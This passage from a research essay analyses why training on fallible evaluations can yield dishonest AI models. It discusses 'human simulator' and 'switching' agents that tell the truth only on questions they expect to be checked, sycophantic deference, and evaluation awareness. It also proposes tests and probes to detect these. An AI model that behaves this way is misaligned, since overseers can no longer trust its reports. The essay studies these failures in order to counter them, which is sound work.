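Theorem 5.1 states that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent, meaning one that always earns the highest expected reward, is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely judgment differs from the most likely truth. The theorem holds because the evaluator's answer to such a question earns more reward than the honest one, so an agent that maximizes reward gives the evaluator's answer.

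In the thousand-question example, labelers favored the wrong side 300 times. A model with only their evidence couldn't have known which 300, so none of these mistakes was learnable to it. A model with the extra 80% signal would disagree with the labelers on about 380 questions and be right on 240 of them. If training rewards it for matching the labelers' answers, its best policy is to give their answer on all 380, and each of those answers is dishonest. More of the labelers' mistakes become learnable as a model becomes better informed.

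Training on outcomes removes most of these mistakes, because the evaluator is now the resolver, whoever declares the result. Some remain, such as when a resolver regularly misreads a certain kind of rule. One learnable mistake is enough for the theorem to apply, since the paper calls an agent honest only if all its answers are. An agent that copied a resolver's rare errors would therefore count as dishonest, but it would be far less worrying than one that copied all its labelers' beliefs.

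Theorem 5.2 applies even if the evaluator is never wrong in training. Suppose the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation that training doesn't cover, and the training method doesn't favor any agent over another when both perform optimally in training. Then training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the right answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so an agent pursuing either one performs optimally there. They lead to different answers only where the evaluator is wrong.

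Suppose the training set contains every question that eventually resolves, with perfect records of the outcomes. For questions that never resolve, the only available evaluator is a person making a judgment. An agent that aims to match the evaluator reports the truth on questions that resolve and human belief on the rest. If more questions resolved, the first group would grow, but the theorem would still hold as long as people would be wrong about some of the remaining questions.

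### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 shows that training may produce the simulator, but not how likely that is. Its assumption of indifference is also strong, because real training methods find some solutions far more easily than others. A method that strongly favored honest models could work well in practice, even without a guarantee.

Both theorems assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard even to define honesty for an AI system whose concepts differ from ours. Theorem 5.1 also requires, among other things, that the agent's answer affect its reward only directly. A forecast that changes the event it predicts breaks this condition.

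The theorems also cover only training based on a model's behavior. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on a model's internals to future work. The Alignment Research Center reviewed several such ideas among the 197 proposals it received for its prize. One was to penalize a reporter if another model could easily adapt the reporter's calculations to predict what people will say, because a human simulator must contain such predictions. But a simulator's calculations could be scrambled to prevent this reuse, and the simulator might still be simpler than an honest reporter.

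Another proposal was to compress the system's internal state until it could still answer questions about the world but no longer reveal what the camera shows. The counterexample is a compressor that first works out what a person would believe and then stores only that. The center wasn't sure this calculation was feasible in practice. It expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others, so the model would again be honest about only some questions.

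### Reasons to expect honesty to carry over

The switching policy is more complicated than honesty. It needs a way to report the model's own estimate, a way to predict human belief, and a way to tell which questions will be checked. If nothing in training rewards the last two, a training method that favors simple solutions is unlikely to produce them. But developers usually train models on human judgments about questions with no recorded outcome, and that training rewards both. The case for expecting truthfulness on unanswered questions is therefore stronger for a model trained only on outcomes than for a typical chat assistant.

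It would also help if models represented truth in the same way for every subject, as Burns's proposal assumes. The evidence is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on statements joined with "and" or "or". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks but did transfer between tests of factual recall. Part of the disagreement may come from which layers researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from a model's early layers sorted simple statements almost perfectly but got negated statements backwards, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers.

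Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested the case most relevant here, in which a model changes its answer to agree with someone. They asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the expert's answer with cases where it kept its own. Probes trained on one kind of ordinary truth, such as facts about the world or statements true by definition, worked well on other kinds. On the expert questions, these probes ranked an honest answer above a sycophantic one only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

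A probe trained on all the subjects together, including examples of sycophancy, did well on all of them. So a general direction existed, but the researchers needed examples of deference to find it. Questions resolved later could supply such examples from real human mistakes. The problem also grew with chat training. In a separate comparison, probes trained on ordinary truths ranked the sycophancy cases correctly 74% of the time in the base version of a Llama model and 62% in the chat version.

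A second hope is that models trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones well, but the evidence is mixed. Some earlier studies found that training on easy problems helped with hard ones almost as much as training on hard ones did. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found less transfer. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, and trained models on one level at a time. Improvements were smaller on levels further from the one used in training, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. Changing the form of a problem can matter even more than changing its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy problems helped with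 harder ones of the same form, but that transfer to a different form was close to zero or negative unless training followed a special two-stage order.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, poorly predict how difficult a question is for a model. A question that people can't answer might therefore be easy for a model, and the step from answered to unanswered questions might be smaller than it looks. But these studies measure whether a model can give the right answer. The switching model can, so they don't show whether it will give that answer when it knows it.

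Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, address that question more directly. They collected models that make statements they internally represent as false and tried to make them honest. The best method combined training on general examples of not deceiving people with prompts that encourage honesty. This is encouraging, but the researchers could measure success only because they had set up the lies.

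### When the labels run out

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods under less convenient conditions and found that none was reliable. Some, like the consistency method of Burns and colleagues, used no labels. Another trained a probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks.

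In one experiment, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt included a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The note lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points for most methods, while adding stray punctuation to one solution instead usually changed accuracy by less than five points. In another experiment, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except one kind of ensemble, which combines many probes, sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness. Belief and opinion were more prominent in the model than truth, so the methods detected those first.

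In a third experiment, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would score the solutions confidently and give the political claims middling scores. But all the methods spread their scores for the political claims almost as widely as those for the mathematics. A model that passed a test on resolved questions might similarly sound certain about a question that has no answer, and no outcome would expose the mistake. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, though they tested only probes and prompts, not fine-tuning, on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

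Christiano has pointed out that simulators may have a weakness, because a simulator that starts from what people can see has to infer the rest, and some inferences are too hard for any computer. Suppose the SmartVault's camera records an encrypted message. The system might represent the original text because it modeled the sender, while a simulator working from the video would have to break the code. If someone publishes the key after labeling, questions about the message can be checked, and this simulator would fail them while an honest reporter would pass. Nobody has described how to produce enough such data, and the data would not rule out a model that reports honestly only when it expects the key to be published.

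### Tests of whether honesty carries over

Christiano's 2021 proposal suggests training a model to answer some categories of question, leaving one category out, and then having people who know the truth check its answers in that category. In his main example, the model trains on questions about French grammar and definitions and is tested on questions about tone. A poor result could mean only that tone is harder, so he recommends comparing the model with one that did train on tone. He thought that training on two categories alone probably wouldn't be enough, and that rewarding plausible answers in the third would help. He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%.

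Later-resolved questions suit this design because a tester can treat slow questions as if they would never resolve. The tester would train three copies of a model:

| Copy | Reward on questions resolved within a month | Reward on questions that take years |
|---|---|---|
| First | Outcome | None |
| Second | Outcome | Outcome |
| Third | Outcome | Agreement with people's forecasts |

All three would then answer new slow questions whose outcomes they haven't seen. If the first copy has nearly the same c as the second, honesty learned on quick questions carries over to slow ones. The third copy should learn the switching policy, which gives the tester an example of how that policy behaves and what it looks like inside the model. To avoid waiting years, the tester could use models trained only on old text, like Luo and colleagues' model, although these may be too weak to know more than people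 did.

Another version trains on forecasts and tests on facts that are settled but unknown, such as unpublished experimental results. A developer who trains on outcomes mostly asks about the future, while labelers mostly judge claims about the past and present, so a model could learn to be honest in its forecasts but defer to labelers about the past and present. The nearest existing result comes from Chandak and colleagues, whose forecasting model became better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and on two collections of academic questions. People already know those answers, so the improvement doesn't show what the model would do where labelers are wrong. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that transfer to expert tournaments and to trading with real money is also untested.

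A model could use that distinction only if it had some way to tell past from future. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested for this by giving models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and checking whether the next word was "was" or "will". Across 13 base models, the switch from past to future tense came within 0.85 years of the end of the training text on average. In one model, a single direction in the activations controlled the choice of tense. Telling models that it was a different year changed the year they stated 94.6% of the time, but moved the switch in tense to that year only 1.7% of the time. So models have an internal boundary between past and future, and a prompt hardly moves it. Nobody has shown that this boundary affects whose beliefs a model reports.

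Models also represent something close to "this is a test". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could separate test prompts from ordinary user requests in every model studied, even though the models rarely mentioned being tested. Such probes may partly detect the style of the prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), models' own judgments of whether a prompt was a test became much less accurate when its format changed. Pushing the activations toward "test" or "ordinary use" also changed behavior, but the models complied with more harmful requests when pushed toward "test". A model that behaves well only when watched would be expected to do the opposite.

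For later-resolved questions, the tester would need a probe for "someone will learn the answer". The probe's training pairs should match in subject and style, like the two questions about the governor. The tester could then push the model toward "nobody will learn the answer" on questions that do resolve, and see whether b rises and c falls. A switching model's answers should move toward the labelers' beliefs, while an honest model's should stay the same. Pushing by the same amount in random directions would show how much the answers change from the disturbance alone.

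An easier check needs no access to activations. Some questions resolve even though nobody expected them to, such as Erdős's 1931 conjecture. The tester could ask people at labeling time how likely each question is to get an answer, then estimate c separately for the likely and unlikely ones. An honest model with the extra signal has c = 0.32 in both groups. A model that follows the formula M = rP + (1 − r)B has c = 0.32r, which is 0.29 when r is 0.9 and 0.06 when r is 0.2. An honest model may also have less information about questions that seem unlikely to resolve, so the tester should compare the tested model with a copy trained on outcomes for both groups.
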